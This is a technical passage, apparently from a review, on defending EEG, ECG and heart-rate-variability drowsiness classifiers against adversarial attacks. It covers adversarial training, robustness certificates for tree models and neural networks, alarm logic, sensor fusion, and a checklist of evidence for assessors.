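$$\bar R=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}X_nX_n^\top,\qquad \tilde X_n=\bar R^{-1/2}X_n.$$

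Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) aligns each person's signals, then trains the network adversarially on them. Alignment needs no labels. With a single electrode, it divides the signal by its typical size, and with several, it also removes the person's typical correlations between electrodes. ABAT made networks more accurate and more robust in tests on five data sets with three types of network, though the tests largely used later recordings from the same people.

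It is harder to classify signals from people who were not in the training data. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) tested this on five data sets by holding out each person in turn. They aligned the signals for every method they compared, so their plain adversarial training, which used the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 0.03 standard deviations, is close to ABAT. SAFE is their own method. The table gives balanced accuracy on unaltered signals.

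| Task | Classes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movements, 10 people | 6 | 38.85% | 29.27% | 41.86% |
| Imagined movements, 9 people | 4 | 50.84% | 51.15% | 53.47% |
| Imagined movements, 14 people | 2 | 77.46% | 74.90% | 78.05% |
| Flashed stimuli, 10 people | 2 | 80.77% | 79.19% | 81.62% |
| Flashed stimuli, 8 patients | 2 | 70.84% | 69.55% | 71.45% |

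Even with alignment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on four of the five data sets, by nearly ten points on the first. Alignment alone therefore does not prevent this loss of accuracy for new people.

SAFE also rescales each batch of signals inside the network by that batch's own mean and spread instead of stored values. During training, it shifts the network's weights slightly in a direction that harms performance, so that the final model depends less on their exact values. Recordings from the people in the training set stay on their own devices, which send only model weights to a central server. Jia and colleagues tested the parts separately on the six-class task, where guessing gives 16.7%. The attacked columns average over three white-box attacks and two black-box ones. The white-box attacks include PGD and a standard set of stronger attacks, neither of which SAFE uses in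 training.

| Training on separate devices, with | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 35.53% | 10.28% | 26.20% |
| Adversarial training | 26.11% | 20.27% | 25.51% |
| Batch rescaling | 42.27% | 12.94% | 40.85% |
| Both | 40.71% | 25.04% | 40.09% |
| Both, plus nudged weights (SAFE) | 41.86% | 27.75% | 41.32% |

Adversarial training alone cut the gap between the clean and white-box scores from 25 points to 6. About half of that reduction came from a lower clean score, and the model ended up only a few points above guessing. Adversarial training brought no gain against black-box attacks, where nearly all the improvement came from batch rescaling. An attacker outside the company would be more likely to use a black-box attack. On one of the flashed-stimulus data sets, adversarial training alone raised both the clean score (from 77.15% to 79.19%) and the white-box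 score (from 67.04% to 72.62%), so it doesn't always lower clean accuracy.

Alignment and batch rescaling could both remove signs of drowsiness that a detector needs. Suppose alpha waves made up a driver's whole signal at one electrode, with a power of 100 units when awake and 144 when drowsy. Aligned over a drive split evenly between the two states, the powers become 0.82 and 1.18. But if the driver is drowsy for the whole drive, alignment sets the average to 1.00, as it would if the driver were awake throughout. The ratio of theta to alpha power would not change, because alignment scales all frequencies at one electrode equally. A car could instead base the alignment on an earlier rested drive, as with the per-person scaling of HRV features. Batch rescaling has the same weakness over a shorter time. Jia and colleagues used batches of eight samples. Eight consecutive eight-second samples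 cover about a minute, and a driver probably stays in one state for that long.

The frequency filter also needs changing for drowsiness, because it keeps only 8 to 30 Hz and would remove most of the theta band. In a two-class test on five people, Wu found that a network scored 49% on raw signals, 48% with alignment alone and 66% with the filter followed by alignment. He didn't test the filter without alignment, so the contribution of each is unclear.

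The group has since combined alignment with more defences. After ABAT, Chen, Jia and Wu (2025) made a wider comparison in *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs*, and Wu writes that combining alignment, data augmentation and adversarial training further improved accuracy and robustness. *A3E* (Chen, Jia and Wu, 2024) added privacy protection, but its method needs some calibration data from each new user. Wu co-authored all of these methods, so an independent replication would be more useful than another variant. Wu also notes that alignment has so far been used only for classification, and lists driver drowsiness estimation among the problems where it has yet to be tried.

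### Defending a network that reads the ECG

The evidence on ECG comes from diagnosing heart disease, which is also a different task from detecting drowsiness. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, used PTB-XL, a large public collection of hospital ECGs, to test defences against the smooth perturbations that Han and colleagues introduced.

CPR, the paper's own defence, splits the recording into heartbeat waves and background, using a mask that marks where the waves lie. One part of the network is trained to reproduce the signal inside the mask, and another to capture the background. Training also requires the first part's output to stay the same when the background comes from a different recording, and to change little under a single-step attack, which is a form of adversarial training.

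| Defence | Clean F1 | F1 under smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median smoothing of the signal | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, which removes noise first | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Plain adversarial training did best and reduced clean accuracy by almost nothing. Jia and Liao label it an "oracle" because the defender knows exactly which attack is coming. The comparison doesn't show how it would do against another attack. CPR did as well as randomised smoothing and needs only a single pass through the network, which would matter on a small in-car processor. But the equal scores are for one attack only, and CPR's proof covers only changes that leave the marked heartbeat waves alone.

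CPR also seems delicate. When Jia and Liao removed its consistency requirement for swapped backgrounds, F1 under attack fell to 0.273, about half the undefended network's score. In their separate test of CPR's parts, the complete method scored 0.613 instead of 0.632, a difference within the spread between runs. On a second ECG collection, which the networks had not trained on, CPR scored 0.437 under attack and the undefended network 0.392. Even without an attack, the undefended network's score fell from 0.796 on the original collection to 0.546 on the new one, nearly as large a drop as the attack caused on the original collection.

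CPR would probably add little to an HRV classifier, because the classifier's beat detector already ignores most smooth changes to the signal. CPR might suit a network that reads the raw ECG. But an attacker who hides beats or adds false ones would probably shift the mask, and the tests do not cover such attacks.

### Do the training examples have to be realistic?

The perturbations used in adversarial training may not need to be realistic. A model that gives the right label for every perturbation in a large set also does so for every perturbation in any smaller set inside it. If a set of crude perturbations, which are quick to make, includes the realistic ones, a developer could train on that set and get protection against the realistic ones without training on them separately.

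In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks. They trained models for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, some on unrealistic examples and some on realistic ones, then attacked them all with realistic examples. For some tasks, the unrealistic examples protected as well as the realistic ones, while for others they brought only a limited improvement. The researchers attribute the difference to where the two kinds of examples lie in the model's internal representation. Unrealistic examples presumably help when they push the model in the same direction as real attacks do, but a developer can't know in advance whether they will do so for heart signals.

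Training on all changes within a set limit should also protect against realistic ones if two conditions hold, but HRV features make both hard to meet. First, the realistic changes must fall within the limit, but one missed heartbeat can raise RMSSD from 30 to 115 ms, far outside any small limit. Second, the model must classify all inputs within the limit correctly, which rarely happens when the limit is large. Much of what it learns may then concern inputs that nobody can produce, like the ordinary PGD examples in Simonetto and colleagues' tests, none of which satisfied the constraints.

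Training on unrealistic examples can also teach a model a shortcut. In the earlier example of the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM), the altered drowsy window had an SD2/SD1 of 2.28, but its SDNN and SDSD implied a ratio of 1.60, a mismatch that no heart produces. If the developer alters only drowsy windows, every mismatched row in the training data is labeled "drowsy", and a boosted-tree model can learn to treat the mismatch itself as a sign of drowsiness. The model would then look nearly immune to A2PM while being no more robust to an attack that changes the RR intervals and recomputes the features. This might be one more reason why Vitorino and colleagues' XGBoost model scored higher under attack after hardening than it had on clean data before hardening. To check for the shortcut, a tester can train a separate classifier to tell altered windows from original ones. If it can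 do so easily, the developer should alter awake windows too, so that a mismatch no longer predicts the label.

The constraints also have uses beyond adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues added new features computed from existing ones, which gives the attacker more relations to satisfy, and found this about as effective as retraining on adversarial examples. In a drowsiness system, the software could reject any row in which SD2/SD1 is inconsistent with SDNN and SDSD. This check takes almost no computation and stops the crude attacks on stored features, but not the truck driver's phone app from the threat model, because features computed from one series of intervals are always consistent.

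Realistic training examples are therefore the safer choice for HRV models, and they take little time to make because HRV features can be recomputed quickly. Realistic examples of raw ECG or EEG take much longer to make, so a developer working with those signals may reasonably start with crude ones. In both cases, the attacks used to test the model have to be realistic.

### A grid of training and test attacks

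Testers can't tell from a hardened model's score under a single attack whether it resists attacks in general or only that one. They should train several versions of the model and run every attack on each. The results in the grid below are invented. Each row is an XGBoost model tested on 100 drowsy and 100 awake windows from people who weren't in its training data. The interval search attack alters RR intervals within physiological limits. The leaf search attack works directly from the model's trees and ignores physiology, and none of the models was trained on it.

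| Training data | Recall, clean | Recall, A2PM | Recall, interval search | Recall, leaf search | False alarms, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original windows | 70% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Drowsy windows duplicated | 80% | 42% | 51% | 28% | 27% |
| With A2PM copies | 79% | 76% | 49% | 27% | 26% |
| With interval-search copies | 68% | 47% | 60% | 36% | 16% |
| With both kinds of copies | 64% | 61% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

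Training with A2PM copies raised the model's recall under A2PM attack from 30 to 76%, but against the other two attacks the model does no better than the one trained with plain duplicates. It has learned to recognise A2PM, and the rest of its improvement comes from classifying more windows as drowsy. Testing only with A2PM would not reveal this, even with a new random seed or a larger step size, because the same program would still generate both the training and the test examples.

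The interval-search copies worked better, although they look less impressive. Training on them raised recall against all three attacks, including the leaf search, and hardly changed the false-alarm rate. The model still missed nearly two-thirds of the drowsy windows under the leaf search. Adding A2PM copies raised recall against A2PM from 47% to 61%. The other differences between these two models were at most four points, too small to interpret with 100 windows of each class.

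False alarms should have their own column because they occur on awake windows, so an attack on drowsy windows doesn't measure them. The model with duplicates raises 27 false alarms per 100 awake windows instead of 15. Raising the model's threshold to bring the rate back to 15% would return its recall to roughly that of the first row. The tester should set the threshold for every row to give a 15% false-alarm rate on the people in the training set, then report the grid again.

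The loss of clean accuracy shown in the first column may be worth accepting when it is small, as with the interval-search copies. In the six-class EEG test, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by almost as much as it raised accuracy under white-box attack. That loss may not be worth accepting, because most drivers will never face an attacker.

Larger losses often mean that the limit is too wide for the gap between the classes. In the sleep-loss study by Duverger and colleagues, mean SDNN was 69 ms in rested drivers and 83 ms in tired ones. An attack that can shift SDNN by 7 ms in either direction can move both the average rested driver and the average tired driver to 76 ms, where no model can label both correctly from SDNN alone. Signs that the limit is too wide are a training loss on altered windows that stops falling early and clean scores that get worse each time the limit grows.

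Some perturbations also change the driver's true state, which makes the original label wrong. A drowsy volunteer who breathes fast on instruction may become more alert for a minute, and training on that window as "drowsy" would then teach the model an error. The experimenters would have to measure reaction time again during the fast breathing or exclude such windows.

Finally, a hardened model can withstand an attack only because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. In a neural network, training may flatten the slope that a gradient attack follows. A transfer test, like the earlier one on tabular models, can detect this problem. If adversarial examples made on the unhardened model lower the hardened model's recall more than the direct attack does, the direct attack's column in the grid overstates the hardened model's robustness.

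## Judging what the results guarantee in a vehicle

A failed attack on a hardened classifier shows only that this attack failed on the signal windows tested. A certificate is stronger because it is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated set can change a stated property of the output. Neither result shows that the vehicle is safe, because safety also depends on the sensors, how the system turns labels into alarms, and whether the driver still takes the alarms seriously after several false ones.

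### When an attack finds nothing

After adversarial training, the XGBoost model with 150-second windows resisted every adversarial example in the heart-rate study. Vitorino and colleagues don't say how many drowsy windows they attacked. The test set had at most 76 windows of that length, so if slightly more than a third were drowsy, it had at most about 29 drowsy windows.

Suppose the attack would succeed on a share $p$ of all such windows. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent windows is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

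$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 29 windows, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is 9.8%, so an attack that works on nearly one drowsy window in ten could still have failed on all 29. One success would have raised the bound to about 15%.

Even 29 is probably too high. An attack can only hide drowsy windows that the model detects, and a model with a macro F1 of 79% presumably misses some. The windows are also not independent, since neighbouring windows overlap and at most eleven people in DROZY can supply drowsy ones. In the worst case, each person's windows all resist the attack or all fail, and the test has at most eleven independent cases.

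| Independent cases, none evaded | 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 (one per person) | 24% |
| 22 (if the model detected 22 of the 29 windows) | 13% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound covers only A2PM, run with the same settings on similar people. An attack that searches the model's leaves might flip every window that A2PM failed to flip.

### Proofs for tree models

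Each window has a smallest change that flips its label. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the size of that change, and a verifier gives a lower limit, below which no change works. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to find the lower limit. Each leaf of a tree has a box, the range of feature values that leads to it. The verifier discards the boxes that the attacker can't reach, then looks for the combination of one leaf per tree with the worst total score. A combination counts only if its boxes overlap, because a single row of features has to reach all of those leaves.

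The invented three-tree model from the comparison of model families adds 0.4 to the drowsiness score if SDNN is above 72 ms, 0.3 if heart rate is below 66 and 0.2 if SDSD is above 31 ms. It subtracts the same amount for each condition that isn't met. Suppose a fourth tree subtracts 0.3 if SDNN is above 73.5 ms and adds 0.3 otherwise. A window with an SDNN of 73 ms, a heart rate of 65.5 and an SDSD of 40 ms then scores 1.2, which means drowsy.

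If the attacker can change SDNN by up to 1 ms, heart rate by up to 0.4 beats a minute and SDSD by up to 5 ms, only the two SDNN trees can change their output. The worst leaves of all the trees add up to −0.2, or "awake", but no real row can reach that total because SDNN would have to be both below 72 ms and above 73.5 ms. The worst score that a real row can produce is 0.4, when SDNN falls to 72 ms. The model therefore classifies this window as drowsy under every permitted change.

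Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have about $10^{18}$ combinations (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020, *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*). Chen and colleagues therefore combine the trees in small groups, discard the impossible combinations within each group and add up the groups' worst scores. This gives a safe lower limit that tightens as the groups grow. The table shows Chen and colleagues' averages for boosted trees on a small medical data set about diabetes, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1.

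| Method | Smallest change, on average | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (upper limit) | 0.064 | 1.70 s |
| Exact solver | 0.049 | 0.06 s |
| Grouped trees (lower limit) | 0.042 | 0.02 s |

The attack overestimated the margin by 30%. On a much harder web-spam data set, its estimate was about 35 times too large. Training the diabetes model against worst-case changes raised the exact margin from 0.049 to 0.112. Because some windows can have almost no margin even when the average is high, a developer should also report the share of drowsy windows that the verifier certifies at a stated limit.

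The time needed to prove robustness depends heavily on the model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the data set. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees, and the time grew exponentially with model size. A model's confidence can't replace a proof, because *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) found it a poor guide to robustness. The same paper found that models with shallow trees tended to be more robust, even at similar accuracy.

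Developers can also train a model that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) requires that when two trees test the same feature, their thresholds lie more than twice the attacker's limit apart. A permitted change to SDNN can then affect only one tree, so the verifier can examine the trees separately and add up the results. This makes verification fast when the limit applies to each feature separately. The restriction is severe for wide limits. If the attacker may move SDNN by 5% of its range, at most ten trees can use SDNN. Proving robustness for a wider limit may also require training a new model.

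Some of the inputs that a verifier considers could not come from a heart. Devos and colleagues let the user add rules that exclude such inputs. Simple HRV rules, such as NN50 never exceeding NN20, can be added directly. The equation for SD2/SD1 is harder to add because their solver works with linear constraints, but a tester could enclose the curve between straight lines. A proof for the enclosed region would still hold for every real input inside it, but any counterexample would need to be checked separately against the equation. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a faster general tool that gives either an exact answer or bounds.

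### Randomised smoothing

Neural networks and nearest-neighbours models need another kind of proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to each of many copies of a signal window and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. A small perturbation to the window would barely change the distribution of the noisy copies, so the vote could shift only slightly.

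*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius within which the vote cannot change:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower confidence bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$, so $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The radius is a bound on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the same measure used for distortion in the EEG drowsiness attack.

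The two-feature classifier from the first section gave its drowsy window a score of 0.70, and the decision boundary lies exactly 0.70 standard deviations away. With $\sigma=0.25$, about 997 of 1,000 noisy copies come out drowsy. The true share is then at least 99.2% with 95% confidence, which gives

$$r=0.25\times2.42\approx0.61.$$

The remaining gap to 0.70 comes from the limited number of copies. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of at most $2.75\sigma$, because a sample with no failures cannot rule out a small failure rate. More noise would allow a larger radius but usually makes the classifier less accurate.

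The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, so the car has to run that vote. If the developer certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the original to save computing time, the certificate does not cover the product. Each radius also holds only with the stated confidence, here 95%.

### Missed beats and replayed recordings

A certified radius applies only in the space where the software adds the noise. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) makes this point about sound, where smoothing a waveform certifies something different from smoothing its features. It recommends that researchers state where the perturbation enters, how large the radius is relative to the signal and what processing follows the noise. Likewise, adding noise to HRV features gives a radius in feature units, while adding it to the ECG gives one in millivolts,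 and neither converts simply into the other.

A single missed beat can shift the features far beyond the certified radius. In the earlier example, it raised SDNN from 50 to 93 ms. One standard deviation of SDNN is 20 ms on the two-feature classifier's scale, so the shift is more than two standard deviations, or about 3.5 times the certified radius of 0.61.

A radius in millivolts is no better. In a recording with 512 samples a second, erasing the 1 mV R wave from the earlier ECG example is a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 3 mV. To cover that perturbation with a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies, the software would have to add noise of about 1.1 mV to every sample, which is more than the height of the R wave.

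Other certificates measure changes in ways better suited to time series. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random elements of a sequence instead of adding noise, and certifies against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. One missed beat turns two RR intervals into one longer interval, which counts as one deletion and one substitution. To use this method, the classifier would have to read the intervals themselves, not a table of features. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch or shrink in time to match another, but it certifies anomaly detectors rather than drowsiness classifiers.

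For missed beats, a tester can often try every case. A window of 133 intervals has 132 inner beats. The tester deletes each in turn, runs the usual cleaning software, recomputes the features and classifies the result. If the label never changes, this proves that no single missed beat can change the window's label. Testing all 8,646 possible pairs of missed beats is still manageable for a small HRV model.

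No useful certificate of this kind can cover a replayed recording. If a phone app sends a window from an earlier drive when the driver was alert, the classifier is right to label those heartbeats "awake". The app misrepresents the source and time of the data, which aren't part of the classifier's input.

### A valid certificate for another question

*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, July 2026) reports an audit in which the EEG network EEGNet passed its certificate check while its accuracy collapsed. EEGNet was classifying which of four movements a person was imagining, so the audit is indirect evidence about drowsiness classifiers. Nine people each supplied one session for training and another for testing.

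The certificate used a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that if the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the network's output scores move by at most $L\varepsilon$. Bindra confirmed that the scores stayed within this limit for all nine people at every perturbation size. Yet at $\varepsilon=0.25$, projected gradient descent lowered mean accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7%, where guessing would give 25%.

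Both results are correct, because the certificate limited only how far the scores could move and did not guarantee which class would score highest. If $L$ is a true upper limit, the check cannot fail, however fragile the network is. The class is guaranteed only if the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by more than about $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$. Bindra also checked this condition, and no example met it at any perturbation size above zero.

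Bindra's constant $L$, the product of limits for the separate layers, was too large to be useful. If five layers can each magnify some input fourfold, the product is 1,024, even if no single input is magnified fourfold by all five. With a lead of 2 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, $L$ would have to be below 5.7 to certify the class. A loose constant does not prove that an example is vulnerable, and Bindra suggests tighter local estimates as the next step.

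Bindra claims in the abstract that this gap also appears in two classical EEG methods. Their accuracy fell by 33.5 and 24.4 points, but according to the main text they had no Lipschitz certificate, so the result shows only that they are vulnerable.

Bindra also tested simulated sensor faults. The table gives a selection.

| Simulated fault | Severity | Accuracy | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
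| None | – | 59.4% | – |
| High-frequency (high-beta) noise | 0.5 | 27.6% | 72% |
| Broadband noise | 0.5 | 28.5% | 69% |
| Signal at half strength | 0.5 | 29.8% | 64% |
| Lost channels | 0.5 | 30.7% | 65% |
| Lost channels | 0.1 | 43.8% | 42% |
| Broadband noise | 0.1 | 56.8% | 16% |
| Recording shifted in time | 32 samples | 57.7% | 12% |

Strong faults did as much damage as the deliberate attack at $\varepsilon=0.25$, or slightly more. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because in the last row it fell by less than two points while one prediction in eight changed. Some wrong answers became right while right ones became wrong, which in a car could make the warning flicker on and off.

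Bindra applied the faults after filtering and standardising the signal, so these figures are not estimates of how a real headset would perform. A device that standardises each recording would cancel out much of any loss of signal strength. A test of a drowsiness classifier should put the fault into the raw recording and report separately how many drowsy windows become "awake" and how many awake windows become "drowsy".

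### From labels to alarms

A classifier with a specificity of 95% mislabels 5% of awake windows as drowsy. If it decides once a minute and every "drowsy" label triggers an alarm, it produces about three false alarms in an hour of alert driving.

Most of a classifier's alarms may be false when drowsiness is rare. For example, a classifier might label each minute of driving, detect 70% of drowsy minutes and mislabel 5% of awake ones. If one two-hour trip in 50 includes ten drowsy minutes, the classifier would give seven correct "drowsy" labels and about 300 false ones over the 50 trips, so only about 2% of its alarms would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of drowsy and awake windows, the same classifier would have a precision of 93%.

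Carmakers can reduce false alarms by requiring several "drowsy" labels in a row before an alarm sounds, but the benefit depends on whether errors cluster. The table assumes 95% specificity and 70% recall. In the clustered case, a false "drowsy" label has a 50% chance of repeating in the next minute, and a missed drowsy window has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
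|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour, one label needed | 3 | 3, in about 1.5 bursts |
| False alarms per hour, two labels in a row needed | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Chance of missing five drowsy windows in a row | 0.2% | 12% |

Real errors cluster because neighbouring windows share half their heartbeats, a loose sensor affects many windows in a row, and some people's drowsiness hardly shows in the features. In the 30-hour sleep-loss study, the support vector machine detected only 8% of one participant's tired windows. Even if that person's errors were independent from window to window, the chance of missing five tired windows in a row would be 66%. A deliberate attack through a modified phone app also clusters errors, because the app alters every window.

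Camera systems face the same trade-off. *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection* (Xie and Xiao, 2026) describes a camera system that decides after 5 to 10 seconds when its network is confident and waits 20 to 30 seconds when it isn't. Compared with a fixed 15-second window, this cut the false-alarm rate from 12.8% to 8.3%, while the share of missed fatigue stayed about the same (17.6% against 18.1%). At one decision a minute, 8.3% would still mean about five false alarms an hour. The false-alarm rate rose to 14.7% on data sets the system had not trained on. An attacker could also delay a decision, even without changing it, by making the network less confident.

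A tester should replay whole drives through the complete warning system and report the number of false alarms per hour, the share of drowsy episodes with no warning, and the delay before the first warning. The tester should repeat the test with an attack that lasts for the whole drowsy episode.

### Safeguards around the classifier

There is little evidence on how well system-level safeguards resist attacks on drowsiness detection. Xie and Xiao, for example, list sensor fusion and personal baselines as future work. Most of what follows is reasoning about how such safeguards would behave.

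A signal-quality check rejects windows with missing beats, too much noise or inconsistent features. It takes little computation and should catch many sensor faults and crude feature attacks. It won't catch a replayed recording, which has perfect quality, or gentle smoothing of the RR intervals. Developers sometimes leave rejected windows out of the score, which can hide a serious weakness. If the check rejects 30% of drowsy windows and the classifier detects 80% of the rest, the system detects only 56% of drowsy windows unless it has another way to detect drowsiness in the rejected ones.

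Sensor fusion combines the heart signal with camera or steering data. How well it resists an attack depends on the rule for combining them. The table uses a hypothetical heart model with 70% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and a camera model with 82% recall and an 8% false-positive rate, close to Xie and Xiao's averages. It assumes independent errors, one decision a minute and an attack that makes the heart model miss every drowsy window.

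| Rule for "drowsy" | Recall, no attack | Recall, heart signal attacked | False labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart model alone | 70% | 0% | 3 |
| Camera model alone | 82% | 82% | 4.8 |
| Either model | 95% | 82% | 7.6 |
| Both models | 57% | 0% | 0.2 |

Requiring both models to agree before the alarm sounds almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker suppress the alarm through whichever sensor is easier to reach. Letting either model trigger the alarm keeps the camera's protection but causes more false alarms. A neural network that learns how to combine the sensors could behave like either rule, so the tester has to attack one sensor at a time and measure the combined output.

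Camera models can be attacked too. In *Robust SleepNets*, Alparslan and Kim (2021) trained networks to tell open eyes from closed ones. The fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy from 95% to 52% on cropped images of eyes and from 90% to 49% on whole faces. Adversarial training barely helped, raising the eye model's accuracy to 54% on new attacks and leaving the face model's at 49%. The adversarially trained face model's precision, recall and F1 match those of a network that gives every image the same label, and a system that labels every image "open" would never warn the driver.

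One result suggests that the study did not find the worst case. Projected gradient descent lowered the eye model's accuracy only to 82%, but with equal limits and sensible settings it should lower accuracy at least as much as the single-step method. Alparslan and Kim suggest that the task is too localised for the attack, but weak settings seem a more likely explanation. They also altered image files rather than the scene in front of a camera, so the study doesn't show that a driver could fool the model by wearing, say, patterned glasses.

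Comparing drivers with their own rested values (a personal baseline) lets an attacker target the baseline. Suppose a driver's SDNN is 40 ms when rested and 54 ms when drowsy. If the driver records the baseline while drowsy, later drowsiness will look normal. This form of poisoning can also happen by accident, such as when someone first uses the car after a night shift. Averaging the baseline over several drives and limiting how fast it can change would make poisoning harder, but a driver who is always tired would still have a baseline recorded while tired.

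The system also needs a safe fallback for when it can't trust the signal. It should tell the driver that heart monitoring has stopped, keep using the steering or camera data, and never treat missing data as "awake". Suppose recall is 80% with the heart signal and 50% without it, and the signal fails during 30% of drowsy driving. Average recall is then 71%. But an attacker who can jam the sensor can hold recall at 50% for as long as they like, so the carmaker can promise only the fallback's performance under that attack.

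### Evidence an assessor should request

The table is for anyone who has to judge a developer's robustness claim, whether or not the law requires the test.

| Evidence to request | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| A written threat model, with the permitted changes in physical units | The report gives only a limit such as 0.1, without saying 0.1 of what |
| Clean and attacked recall on people who were not in the training data | The developer split the data at random by window |
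| The number of drowsy windows, people and initially detected windows, with an upper bound on the attack's success | "No successful attacks" rests on a few dozen windows |
| Results from several attacks, including one that suits the model family | A single attack served for both training and testing |
| Recall when an unaltered awake recording replaces the drowsy one | Nobody tested replay, or the report calls it out of scope without naming another safeguard |
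| The exact property that a certificate proves, and the share of drowsy windows that are both correct and certified | The certificate limits how far the output moves, or the report gives only an average radius |
| Proof that the car runs the certified version of the model | The developer removed the noisy votes or retrained the model after certification |
| Tests with missed beats, lost channels and noise, inserted before any filtering or cleaning | The faults enter after standardisation, or the score leaves out rejected windows |
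| False alarms per hour, missed episodes and warning delays over whole drives | The report multiplies error rates from single windows as if they were independent |
| Results for each person, including the longest run of misses | The average hides someone whose drowsiness the model almost never detects |
| Recall of the combined system with each sensor attacked or missing in turn | The developer attacked only one model, outside the system |
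| The rules for setting and updating a personal baseline | One drive in an unknown state sets the baseline |
| A repeat of the tests after every change to the sensor, the cleaning software, the model or the alarm rule | The results describe an earlier version |
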